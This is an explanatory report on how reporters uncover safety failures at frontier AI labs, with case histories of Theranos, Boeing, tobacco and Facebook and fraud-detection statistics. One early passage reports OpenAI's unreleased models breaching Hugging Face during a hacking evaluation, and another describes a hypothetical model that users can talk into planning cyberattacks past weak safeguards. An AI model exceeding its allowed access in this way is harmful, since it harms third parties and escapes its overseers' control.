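# Investigative journalism and safety failures at AI labs

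## How a hidden safety problem becomes a news story

Investigative journalism reveals hidden matters of public importance. Professional groups word their definitions differently, but *What Is Investigative Journalism?*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), finds that they broadly agree it centers on systematic, original research that often unearths secrets. Someone in power may have deliberately concealed the facts, or the facts may be public but obscured by what *Story-Based Inquiry* (Hunter, 2026), a UNESCO manual for reporters, calls "a chaotic mass of facts and circumstances". Publishing a batch of leaked documents does not qualify, because GIJN holds that a leak can start an investigation but the reporter must then go on to other records and other people.

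Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, notes that these models take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then run many applications. A fault in one model can therefore turn up in many products.

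A safety failure at an AI lab is a harmful incident, a skipped or weakened safeguard, an ignored internal warning, or a false public statement about any of these.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, reported a security breach. A week later, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the breach while the company was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

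Journalists have also reported on a warning that OpenAI is accused of ignoring. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that in June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user's descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. The company banned the account but did not call the police. In February 2026 the user became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry", Fortune (2026) reported. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits claim OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, and that the company denies this.

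*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose internal tests show that users can talk its new model into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under intense pressure to compete with its rivals' newest releases, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model.

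In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1–2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of the article. The company may have meant the pledge when it made it, so it was not necessarily a lie, but outsiders who relied on it were still misinformed.

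### From tip to follow-up

Suppose an engineer at Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company contacts a reporter. The tip is only a claim, so the reporter first turns it into a hypothesis, a short statement that evidence can support or refute. To check the hypothesis "The company released the model knowing that its safeguards did not work", the reporter needs to find out whether the test took place, what it found, who read the results, and what the company then told the public. GIJN advises reporters to settle early on a "minimum story", one worth publishing even if the full hypothesis fails. Here it might be that the test took place and that the company's public account left out the result. The work may still end at this point, for example because the engineer changes their mind or an editor decides that the newsroom lacks the time, contacts or technical knowledge.

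The reporter next looks for documents, such as the test report, messages about it, and the minutes of the release decision. These are stronger evidence than anyone's memory, but they are also the easiest way to expose a source. Some printers add tiny marks to a page that encode the time and the device, and photographs can contain location data. Hunter tells reporters to ask how many other people have seen a document, because the fewer there are, the more easily an employer can work out who leaked it. In some countries, possessing certain papers is a crime. A careful reporter may decide that a document is too dangerous to publish, or even to keep.

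A second source has to confirm the account from personal knowledge. If nobody will go on the record, Hunter's rule of thumb is to find at least four unnamed sources and check that they did not all hear it from the first one. If only five people read the test report, the reporter may not find four who will talk, and the story may never be published.

The reporter also needs an expert who had no part in the events and can judge whether the test was sound and whether the attacks would work against real systems. Hunter recommends vetting the expert as well, for current knowledge and good standing. But an expert who has never had access to the model without its safeguards may be able to say only that the results look plausible, which an editor may find too weak to print.

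Before publication, the reporter puts every criticism to the company and gives it reasonable time to answer. Newsrooms call this a "no surprises" policy. It protects them in court and also produces evidence. The reporter Deborah Nelson, whom Hunter quotes, has heard enough admissions at this stage to call them "deadline confessions". The company's answer can also give the newsroom good reason to drop the story, for example by showing that the company fixed the flaw before release. Clothilde Redfern, who runs Reporters Shield, a legal defence organisation for journalists, says in Hunter's manual that reporters often receive a formal threat to sue instead of a comment. The company's lawyers may also ask a court to block publication.

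Legal review overlaps with fact-checking. A checker goes through the text line by line, and a lawyer asks what the newsroom could prove in court. The edits can be tiny, such as changing "he remembers nothing", which is unprovable, to "he says he remembers nothing", which needs only a recording. According to Hunter, courts in most countries look for similar faults in a libel case: too little proof, disregard of contrary evidence, or a personal motive with no public interest behind it. Unnamed sources are a weakness because a newsroom that cannot produce a witness may lose even when its story is true. A small outlet may give up earlier because of the cost alone. Redfern says that many suits against reporters are meant to intimidate them into backing down, not to win.

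Publishing a story does not guarantee results. Hunter once waited eleven years for one of his prize-winning stories to have an effect. He draws on research by David Protess and colleagues, who found that investigations mostly get results when officials or civic groups take up the matter alongside reporters, and less often through public outrage alone. Authorities can compel testimony and seize records, which reporters cannot, but they need a legal basis. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether their imaginary company broke any law, so a regulator could believe the story and still have no power to act.

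### Contracts and secrets

Two kinds of contract and one kind of property stand between the engineer and the reporter.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids someone from revealing an organisation's confidential information. A nondisparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the organisation, even on the basis of public facts. Bullock and Arnold recount that OpenAI pressed departing staff to accept very broad versions of both until the terms became public in May 2024. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The law itself protects trade secrets, so an employee who never signed an NDA can still get into trouble for revealing them.

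An engineer who described unpublished test results to a reporter would breach an NDA. An engineer who left the company and called its published safety record a disgrace would breach only a nondisparagement agreement, and one who handed over the company's method for training the model would expose a trade secret. A single test report can raise more than one of these problems, because it may contain both a finding the public needs and technical details a competitor would pay for. Bullock and Arnold argue for stronger whistleblower protection, but they accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to rivals. They also point out that an NDA can silence people even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because the prospect of a lawsuit deters them.

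### What a reader can check

Reporters and sources negotiate how much of a source's identity will appear in print. Oxford University Press's teaching material for journalism students lists four levels of attribution. A table of these levels needs two more rows to cover documents.

| Basis of the claim | What the outlet can print | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Exact words, with name and title | Who is speaking, what their job and interests are, whether they have said otherwise elsewhere |
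| On background, or "not for attribution" | Exact words, with a description such as "a former employee" | Whether the description suggests real knowledge |
| Deep background | The information, without quotation or attribution | Nothing beyond the outlet's reputation |
| Off the record | Generally nothing, unless the reporter finds the fact elsewhere | Nothing |
| Document published | The text itself | Wording, date and context; specialists can examine it too |
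| Document seen but not published | The reporter's summary or short quotations | Whether the company disputes the account, or a later release bears it out |

Journalists disagree about what some of these terms mean, especially "off the record". The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* therefore advises reporters to drop the jargon and agree in plain words on exactly what they will print. How reporters describe an unnamed source also matters. Readers can learn how the source knows from "a person who read the board meeting minutes", but not from "an anonymous source". An accurate description can still mislead. Lewis Libby, chief of staff to US Vice President Dick Cheney, once asked a New York Times reporter to call him a "former Hill staffer". He had once worked in Congress, but the description hid the fact that he was speaking from inside the White House.

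Large newsrooms restrict the use of anonymous sources. The Associated Press allows them when the source is credible and has direct knowledge, the facts are important, and the reporter can get them in no other way. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) describes a similar test at the US public broadcaster NPR, where only certain senior editors can approve an unnamed source and the story must explain why the source is unnamed. Readers cannot see this vetting. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey quoted by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68% of Americans said that an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible.

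Most stories about AI labs contain claims with different grades of sourcing, so it helps to read them claim by claim. In the Wall Street Journal article on Tumbler Ridge, the statement that OpenAI considered calling the police comes from the company itself, which had little reason to invent it. The description of what the user typed comes from "people familiar with the matter", and readers have to take it on trust. Fortune (2024) combined named and unnamed sources in its report on the superalignment team's shortage of computing power. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as one of the team's leaders, had publicly complained about the shortage, and five unnamed sources who knew the team's work backed him up. Readers could take into account Leike's possible grievance against OpenAI, and the other five sources made it less likely that the complaint was his alone.

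### Why AI labs are hard to report on

Journalists face some of these difficulties when they investigate any company. Four others are specific to frontier AI labs, or at least more severe there.

Bullock and Arnold write that often only the people who helped create a model have the information and expertise to see its risks. Because so few people know enough, reporters have trouble finding a second source, and the first is easy to identify.

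Those few also have a lot to lose. Labs pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An employee who exposes a serious failure may lower the value of her own equity and her colleagues', even if the company never retaliates.

The evidence of a hidden safety problem is in the lab's internal tests and logs. Reporters who investigate a landlord or a polluter can begin with court files, property registers and inspection reports, but no public office keeps records of what a model did in testing. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in the industry and listed safety practices and testing before release among the poorly documented areas. Logs are also hard to interpret without help from the people who made them.

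Finally, a safety failure may have no visible victim. Hunter observes that a reporter's hypothesis typically begins from a visible effect, such as a person who has suffered an injustice. Tumbler Ridge had victims and a town that wanted answers, but Bullock and Arnold's imaginary company has so far harmed nobody. Its failure was to risk other people's safety, and if the attack never comes, there will be no victim to contact a newsroom.

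How much of what goes wrong inside frontier AI labs can reporters uncover, and does their reporting change what the labs do? Case histories from blood testing, aircraft, tobacco and social media show how reporters have got past corporate secrecy before, but they overrepresent success because investigations dropped for lack of a second source are seldom written up. Statistical studies can test whether press scrutiny changes companies' behaviour in general, though mostly in industries unlike AI. Reporting on AI labs since 2024 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period. Research on the people who speak out, and on the law that protects or exposes them and the reporters they talk to, helps in judging whether more such reporting is possible.

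## Case histories from other industries: Theranos, Boeing, tobacco and Facebook

Theranos, Boeing, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and Facebook all had internal findings that contradicted what they told customers, regulators or investors, and reporters eventually published those findings. Reporters published Facebook's within months of an employee leaving with the documents. One of the key Brown & Williamson memos was thirty-one years old when it was published, and the Boeing story came out only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

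### Theranos

Theranos, a California blood-testing start-up that investors valued at $9 billion, sold more than 240 tests and advertised that it could run all of them on a few drops of blood. In *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, published in The Wall Street Journal, Carreyrou (2015) reported that the company was using its own machine, the Edison, for only 15 tests in December 2014, according to a former senior employee. The lab ran the others on ordinary machines, about 60 with finger-prick-sized samples diluted to get enough volume and about 130 with blood drawn from the arm. Dilution lowered the concentration of the substances being measured below the machines' approved range, which made errors more likely.

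The most serious allegation concerned proficiency testing, which US laboratories use to prove that they are accurate. Several times a year, accredited organisations send each lab samples to test, and the lab passes if its results are close to those of similar labs. Federal rules require the lab to handle these samples as it handles patients' blood. Early in 2014 Theranos employees split some of the samples between Edisons and other companies' machines, and got different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. The company was using Edisons for all four tests on patients.

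When an employee asked which results to send in, Theranos's president, Sunny Balwani, replied that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated by folks with no legal background taking legal positions". Former employees say he told the lab to stop running the samples on the Edisons and report only the results from the other machines. Theranos responded that its technology had no peer group for comparison and that it had been open with regulators.

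Insiders complained to the government and the company before they went to the press. In March 2014 an employee using the alias Colin Ramirez described the handling of the samples to New York State's public-health laboratory. An official there replied that it sounded like "a form of PT cheating". The state forwarded a formal complaint to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. On 11 April Tyler Shultz, who had worked at Theranos for eight months, emailed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to complain about doctored research and ignored quality checks, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Holmes passed the email to Balwani, who belittled Shultz's mathematics. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Shultz also complained to New York under an alias.

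The Journal's article appeared eighteen months after that email, and in the meantime magazines had made Theranos famous. In *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?*, Parloff (2015) acknowledged that his 2014 Fortune cover story had helped, and called the Journal's findings "deeply disturbing".

Carreyrou had four former employees as sources, along with internal emails and the correspondence with New York. He also had patients' medical records, which let him check what the insiders told him. A doctor in Phoenix received a potassium result from Theranos that was close to the critical threshold. Another lab repeated the test three days later and found nothing wrong.

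Theranos fought the story before and after publication. Its lawyers threatened to sue the widow of one of its scientists after she spoke to the Journal. Company representatives visited doctors and patients who had talked to Carreyrou and asked them to sign statements that he had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused. The company's general counsel, when asked how the lab prepared its samples, said the methods were trade secrets.

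Theranos treated Shultz worse. It accused him of leaking trade secrets and breaking his NDA, sent lawyers to press him for the names of other informants, and hired private investigators to follow him. His family's legal bills came to more than $400,000, according to KQED. Michigan Public (2022) reported that his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, refused to take his side at the time. A week after the article, Holmes defended the company at the Journal's technology conference by saying that "regulators have looked at it", according to *Blood-test startup Theranos defends 'integrity'* (2015).

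Regulators looked at Theranos again after the article, and CMS inspectors were in its laboratory in Newark, California, by 20 November 2015, five weeks after publication (Nusca, 2016, *Theranos Practices 'Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patient Safety,' Government Says*). In January 2016 CMS found "immediate jeopardy" to patients, meaning a breach of the rules that has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death (The Washington Post, 2016, *CMS*). In May the Journal reported that Theranos had voided two years of Edison results. In July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, banned Holmes from the business for two years and imposed a penalty of $10,000 a day (FDAnews, *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*). In January 2022 Holmes was found guilty on four charges of defrauding investors (Dark Daily, 2022).

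CMS had received the New York complaint about a year and a half before its inspectors arrived. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the inspection, but CMS also inspects laboratories on a regular cycle, so the dates alone do not prove it.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than older 737s, and Boeing had to mount them farther forward, which changed how the plane handled close to a stall. To compensate, the company added software called MCAS, which automatically swivels the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the flight manuals. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

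Dominic Gates, a reporter at The Seattle Times, found out what Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software when applying for approval. His sources were current and former engineers who had worked on the evaluation or knew the key document, Boeing's "System Safety Analysis". They spoke anonymously to protect their jobs at the FAA and other aviation organisations. His article of 17 March 2019, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb* (2020), relies on a few numbers.

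According to the safety analysis, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5. Flight tests then showed that the software needed more force, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. FAA engineers learned the new figure from a bulletin that Boeing sent to airlines after the Lion Air crash. The analysis also failed to account for MCAS resetting each time a pilot countered it, which allowed it to move the tail by another 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations were enough to push the tail to its limit, compared with about eight at 0.6 degrees.

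The design also failed to meet the standard implied by Boeing's own safety analysis. Boeing's engineers had rated an MCAS malfunction during an extreme manoeuvre as "hazardous", meaning it could seriously injure or kill a small number of people. A system with that rating must have less than a one in 10 million chance of failing, so it typically needs at least two separate inputs. The MAX had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS read only one. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer who spoke on the record, said he did not think this "passes muster".

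Gates did not report any legal threats. His article *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that Boeing had already defended the design to the FAA seven weeks after the crash, saying there had been "No process violation or non-compliance". The Seattle Times sent Boeing detailed questions on about 6 March, and the company took ten days to reply. It declined to discuss the flaws because of the crash investigation, and complained of "significant mischaracterizations". Pressure on insiders had started years before the newspaper's inquiries. In May 2019 the newspaper reported that in 2016 Boeing had removed a senior engineer from the MAX programme less than a month after his colleagues backed his demand for stricter tests of the engines' fire-suppression system.

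On 10 March, four days after the questions went out, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. The FAA had already grounded the plane on 13 March, citing similarities between the two flight paths, when Gates's article came out on 17 March. The article explained how a dangerous design had got through certification, and Fortune (2019) called it one of the most detailed accounts yet. By May Boeing faced lawsuits, congressional hearings and a criminal investigation.

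Publishing on 6 March would probably not have saved the second plane, since the FAA had known since the autumn that MCAS was involved in the Lion Air crash and had kept the MAX flying. But the fix that Boeing outlined the day after the second crash, with two sensors, one activation at a time and a limit on the movement, matched what the engineers had told the newspaper before the crash. Reporters normally give a company time to answer out of fairness and legal caution, but when the product is in daily use, people can be hurt during that time.

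### Tobacco

Doctors had shown long before the 1990s that smoking kills, but the tobacco companies still hid how much they themselves knew. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that nicotine was not addictive.

Yeaman's memo became public because of Merrell Williams, a paralegal earning $9 an hour at a Louisville, Kentucky, law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. The firm hired him in 1988 to sort through internal papers for anything that could hurt the company in court. Over four years he took thousands of pages out under his clothes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013).

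Williams offered the papers to an investigative reporter, an anti-tobacco group and a federal prosecutor, but none of them would take them. A lawyer acting for him demanded a $2.5 million settlement from Brown & Williamson, and the company got an injunction that barred Williams from discussing the papers even with his own lawyer. Eventually Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi trial lawyer, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew the documents to Washington and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had questioned the tobacco executives. Philip Hilts of The New York Times got a set from someone in government and published the first stories in the spring of 1994. On 12 May, Stanton Glantz, a medical professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a box of about 4,000 pages from a sender using the name "Mr Butts", after a cartoon cigarette.

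Williams had taken the papers and tried to get money for them, and Scruggs bought him a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for more than a year. This might have discredited the story if it had depended on his word, but the papers were Brown & Williamson's own, as the company helped to confirm. *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996) recounts that when the company's lawyer visited the university library where Glantz had put the box and demanded the return of stolen property, Glantz took this as proof that the documents were genuine.

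Brown & Williamson sent investigators to watch the library's reading room and sued the university. It lost in June 1995, when the California Supreme Court declined to block publication, and the library began putting the documents online within a day. The company also subpoenaed Hilts and other journalists to find out where they had got the papers, and lost. It had more success deterring book publishers, none of which it sued. By Weiner's account, more than two dozen turned down Glantz's book about the documents. Several denied that legal concerns played any part, but an editor at the New Press said ten lawyers in a row had told her that the company would sue whether or not it had a case, and that the cost could put the press out of business. The University of California Press accepted the book.

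In 1995 the Journal of the American Medical Association published five articles on the papers by Glantz and his colleagues. According to Cummings and Pollay in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, President Bill Clinton later said that the published summaries had influenced his decision to propose regulating nicotine as a drug. In 1998, ten years after Williams started work at the law firm and thirty-five years after Yeaman wrote his memo, the major companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion. The states' lawyers had used Williams's documents to reach that settlement. A separate settlement with Minnesota released some 33 million more pages.

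### The interview that CBS held back

Brown & Williamson fired Jeffrey Wigand, its head of research, in March 1993, and he signed a confidentiality agreement to get his severance benefits. In September the company accused him of breaking the agreement by discussing his severance terms with another executive, sued him, and suspended his severance pay and health insurance. Wigand, who had a daughter with spina bifida, signed a stricter agreement in November and got the benefits back, according to *anatomy of a decision*, a chronology by the US public-television documentary series Frontline.

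Lowell Bergman, a producer at the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, met Wigand in early 1994 and paid him about $12,000 to help interpret another tobacco company's papers. In an interview with the programme on 3 August 1995, Wigand alleged that Brown & Williamson had knowingly used a cancer-causing flavouring in pipe tobacco and scrapped plans for a safer cigarette.

In September CBS's lawyers called Bergman in. They feared that Brown & Williamson would sue CBS for getting Wigand to break his contract. They did not fear a libel suit, because they did not think the story was false. On 2 October CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, decided against running the interview. Don Hewitt, the programme's executive producer, compared the risk to "a $15 billion gun pointed at your head".

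The company had not yet threatened CBS over the interview. *Fighting Back* (Shepard, 1996) lists the network's other concerns. ABC had just apologised to Philip Morris over a report about nicotine and paid about $15 million in legal fees. Westinghouse was about to buy CBS for $5.4 billion, and Kaden stood to make nearly $1.2 million from the sale. The son of CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, ran the tobacco company Lorillard and was under investigation for his testimony to Congress. A CBS spokesman said the merger had nothing to do with the decision. Mike Wallace, who had interviewed Wigand, later told PBS that the reason was "pure and simple, money" and that the programme had fully confirmed the story. But Bergman told Shepard that he had still needed a month or two to check Wigand's allegations.

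Other newsrooms published most of the interview's content before CBS aired it. On 18 October The Wall Street Journal, with Wigand's guidance but without naming him, described internal reports on how cigarette makers used ammonia compounds to deliver more nicotine. In November the New York Daily News obtained the *60 Minutes* script and named him, and Brown & Williamson sued him within days. The company also hired investigators to search his past and a publicist to place damaging stories about him, according to McSpotlight's transcript of the eventual broadcast. Wigand then gave sworn testimony in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. The Journal published the transcript of that testimony on 26 January 1996, and CBS showed the interview on 4 February, six months after recording it.

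### Suits for inducing a breach of contract

CBS feared a claim of tortious interference, or inducing breach of contract. A company bringing this claim argues that the newsroom knew the source had promised to keep quiet, persuaded the source to talk anyway, and caused damage by publishing the result. The company does not have to allege that anything in the story is untrue. Truth is a defence to libel, but in an interference case it can increase the damages, because customers and juries are more likely to act on a true story.

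Goodale (1995), in *'60 Minutes' v. CBS and Vice Versa*, set out how a New York court would decide such a case. James Goodale had represented The New York Times when it published the Pentagon Papers. Under New York law the interference has to be intentional and also improper, and the company usually has to prove both. To decide what is improper, a judge weighs seven things:

- what the newsroom did to get the information
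- its motive
- the employer's interest in secrecy
- the interest the newsroom was promoting, including any public interest
- the value to society of protecting each side
- how directly the newsroom caused the breach
- how the parties stood to one another, for instance as business competitors

Goodale thought CBS would have won easily because its motive was to inform people about a health danger, it did not compete with Brown & Williamson, and Wigand had been eager to talk for months. He counted the earlier consulting fee as "a slight minus, at worst", and he knew of no reported case in which anyone had brought this claim alone against a news organisation for publishing. Other media lawyers were less sure. CBS had also promised to cover Wigand's costs if the company sued him for libel, and told him it would not air the interview without his permission. Victor Kovner told Shepard that giving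 a source something of value was "troublesome", because it looked like an inducement.

CBS could have agreed with Goodale about the odds and still backed down. If the possible damages were really $15 billion, even a 1% chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $150 million, ten times what ABC had just paid. A newspaper with less to lose, or an owner not in the middle of a sale, could have looked at the same law and gone ahead.

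In the same years, companies were also suing news organizations on grounds other than libel. Shepard describes how the supermarket chain Food Lion sued ABC for fraud and trespass after a producer got a job in one of its stores and filmed with a hidden camera. A meat packer sued CBS for trespass and violating trade secret law, but failed to keep the footage off the air. In such cases, lawyers and other journalists argue about how the reporter behaved rather than about the safety problem.

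Goodale's confidence depended on two assumptions, that Wigand's information was true and that it was not a trade secret. An AI lab could challenge the second if a leaked test report also described its training methods, because its interest in secrecy would then count for more among the factors Goodale listed than Brown & Williamson's did. A reporter who wants only the safety finding would be wise not to take the technical part from the source.

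### Facebook

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election and civic issues at Facebook (now Meta), left in May 2021 after copying tens of thousands of internal documents, including the company's research into the effects of its products. Her lawyers accused Facebook of misleading investors about its role in political division, human trafficking and harm to teenagers' mental health (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). Haugen said that Facebook had strengthened its safety settings for the 2020 US election and relaxed them as soon as it was over to boost growth.

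Haugen planned her disclosures more carefully than Williams or Shultz had. According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, she first found a lawyer at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, who helped her get federal whistleblower protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and plan the release of the documents. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal, which began its "Facebook Files" series in September 2021. She appeared on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified in the Senate two days later. CBS News reported that a group of 17 US news organisations then worked through redacted copies of the documents Congress had received.

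The SEC regulates what companies tell investors but has no authority over the safety of a social network. Haugen's lawyers therefore compared Facebook's public statements with its internal findings and argued, in at least eight complaints, that the discrepancies amounted to deceiving shareholders. The legal website Just Security wrote that Facebook might have more to fear from the SEC than from Congress. The SEC did not immediately say whether it would act, according to the Press Herald.

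Facebook could not stop the story, because a newspaper and two branches of government already had the documents by the time it knew who had taken them. Instead, it played them down, and even attacked its own research, according to LittleSis' *Frances Haugen*, a profile in an online database of powerful people. That defence is risky because if a company calls its internal studies unreliable, people may ask what else it was relying on.

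The first articles came out about four months after Haugen left Facebook, while the Theranos and tobacco stories took far longer. Haugen had her documents before she left, and the reporters did not need a second insider to show that the research existed.

### What each story needed

The cases differ in how far outsiders could check the product, in which authority could act, and in whether anyone had to die first.

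| Case | What outsiders could check | Who could act | Deaths before the story | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | A patient's blood, at another lab | CMS, which could close the laboratory | None reported | 19 months after the complaint to New York |
| Boeing | Flight data from the first crash | The FAA, which could ground the plane | 346 | Under five months after the first crash |
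| Tobacco (Williams) | The health effects of smoking, but not what the company knew | State attorneys general, through the courts | Very many, over decades | About six years after he started work at the law firm |
| Facebook | What users saw, but not the internal research | The SEC, over statements to investors | Not part of the central claims | About four months after Haugen left |

Of the four cases, Theranos was the only one in which an ordinary customer could test the product cheaply. That made it much easier to publish what anonymous insiders said, because a doctor with no stake in the company could show that a result was wrong. In the Boeing case, flight recorder data also provided some independent evidence, but only after a plane had crashed. The tobacco and Facebook stories depended on documents, because outsiders could not learn from the products themselves what Brown & Williamson's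 lawyers thought in 1963 or what Facebook's researchers had concluded about teenagers.

Outsiders can uncover some of a frontier AI lab's secrets by testing its products, but not others. Anyone can ask a public chatbot a question and publish the answer, though the same question may get a different answer next time and the company may change the model overnight. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model this way, and they can't find out from a chatbot what the lab's staff knew before releasing it.

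Consequences came faster when a regulator had the power to act, but they were not guaranteed. CMS could close a laboratory, but it had the New York complaint for a year and a half before sending inspectors. The FAA could ground a plane, but it had left much of the MAX's safety assessment to Boeing employees. A later New York Times investigation found that the agency gave the company nearly complete control, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*. No federal agency clearly had the power to regulate nicotine, so the states sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers.

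Where safety law was weak, the law against deceiving investors sometimes applied instead. Haugen's lawyers based their complaints on it, and Holmes was convicted under it. Theranos was privately held, so this law can matter even for a lab that isn't publicly traded. Bullock and Arnold's imaginary AI company may not have broken any safety rule, but it publicly misdescribed its test results. If it told investors the same thing, a prosecutor or the SEC might have grounds to investigate.

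Deaths were neither necessary to expose a company nor enough to hold it accountable. The Journal published its Theranos story based on alarming test results, without any death it could attribute to the company. Smoking had killed people on a huge scale for decades, yet by Hilts's count the tobacco companies had won all of some 800 lawsuits before the documents came out. Deaths mattered most in the Boeing case, because the FAA acted only after the second crash.

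All four stories had written evidence from inside the company and people who could explain it. Boeing's evidence was unusual because the company had to give its safety analysis to the FAA, and regulators abroad also got copies. Engineers who did not work for Boeing could therefore describe the analysis to a reporter, and Boeing could not fire them. If an AI lab never has to show a test report to anyone outside, only its own employees can describe the report to a reporter.

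### The stories that never came out

These cases are famous because the reporters succeeded, which limits what anyone can learn from them. All four stories had documents, but a reporter who has just received some can't learn from these cases how often such investigations succeed. The rate could be four in four or four in four hundred, and the investigations that failed left almost nothing to count.

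Some of the tobacco reporting that news organizations blocked is known because there were so many lawsuits and because journalists argued for so long about what had gone wrong. In *philip hilts*, a Frontline interview with the New York Times reporter, Hilts says he learned only later that ABC had obtained a batch of the Brown & Williamson papers before he did. As he understood it, ABC's lawyers told the journalists they could not use the papers and took them away. If nobody else had received a copy, the papers would have gone unreported. Hilts also says that some editors at his own newspaper fought nearly every tobacco story, arguing that everyone already knew smoking was dangerous, and that some of the stories never ran.

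In March 1994 ABC dropped a documentary about the tobacco industry. An ABC executive called it a "boring" rehash, and the public could judge it only because someone leaked the tape to Mother Jones (*See for yourself*). All these failures came to light because other reporters published the larger story. If every newsroom had given up, nobody would have been interviewed about why they did.

The delays in the table have the same flaw. They cover only secrets that came out, because a secret still being kept has no end date. The average delay for all hidden safety problems must therefore be longer than these cases suggest, and nobody can say by how much.

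The missing cases can also include successes. While Carreyrou was reporting, Theranos deleted from its website the claim that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood, which readers know because the article ran. If a company fixes a fault after a reporter's first call and the newsroom then drops the story, the reporter has made people safer, but no one outside will hear of it. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by starting from a list of known frauds and asking who uncovered each one, though the list will omit frauds that nobody uncovered.

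## Statistical studies of the press as a check on companies

The press can make companies safer by detecting misconduct after it happens or by deterring it, since managers behave better when they fear exposure. Researchers can study detection by checking who uncovered each known fraud. Deterrence is harder to study because it leaves no misconduct to count, so economists compare how companies behaved in places where press coverage suddenly shrank or grew with how they behaved elsewhere.

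### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who first exposed each known fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 class actions, lawsuits that investors bring as a group. Law firms file these almost automatically when a share price drops, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that became public, along with many weak claims.

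Dyck and colleagues used six filters to remove weak claims. They kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, over frauds that ended after a 1995 law made frivolous suits harder to bring. This left 501 suits. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and a few special types, such as disputes over how banks allocated shares in new listings. From the remaining 230, they removed 14 in which the company could not have known about its coming troubles when it made the optimistic statements investors sued over. The final 216 are alleged frauds, since companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything.

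For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had started the chain of events. A law student and at least one of the three researchers coded every case separately, and the researchers recoded them all a year later. Their answers sometimes differ from the popular account. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal, although the media usually call Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

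They also looked for short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls and have good reasons to hide their part in a leak. If bets against a company had been unusually high in the three months before the news, they credited short sellers.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds. People outside the company's management found the other 152, and the study's well-known percentages are shares of those 152.

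| Who first brought the fraud to light | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
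| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
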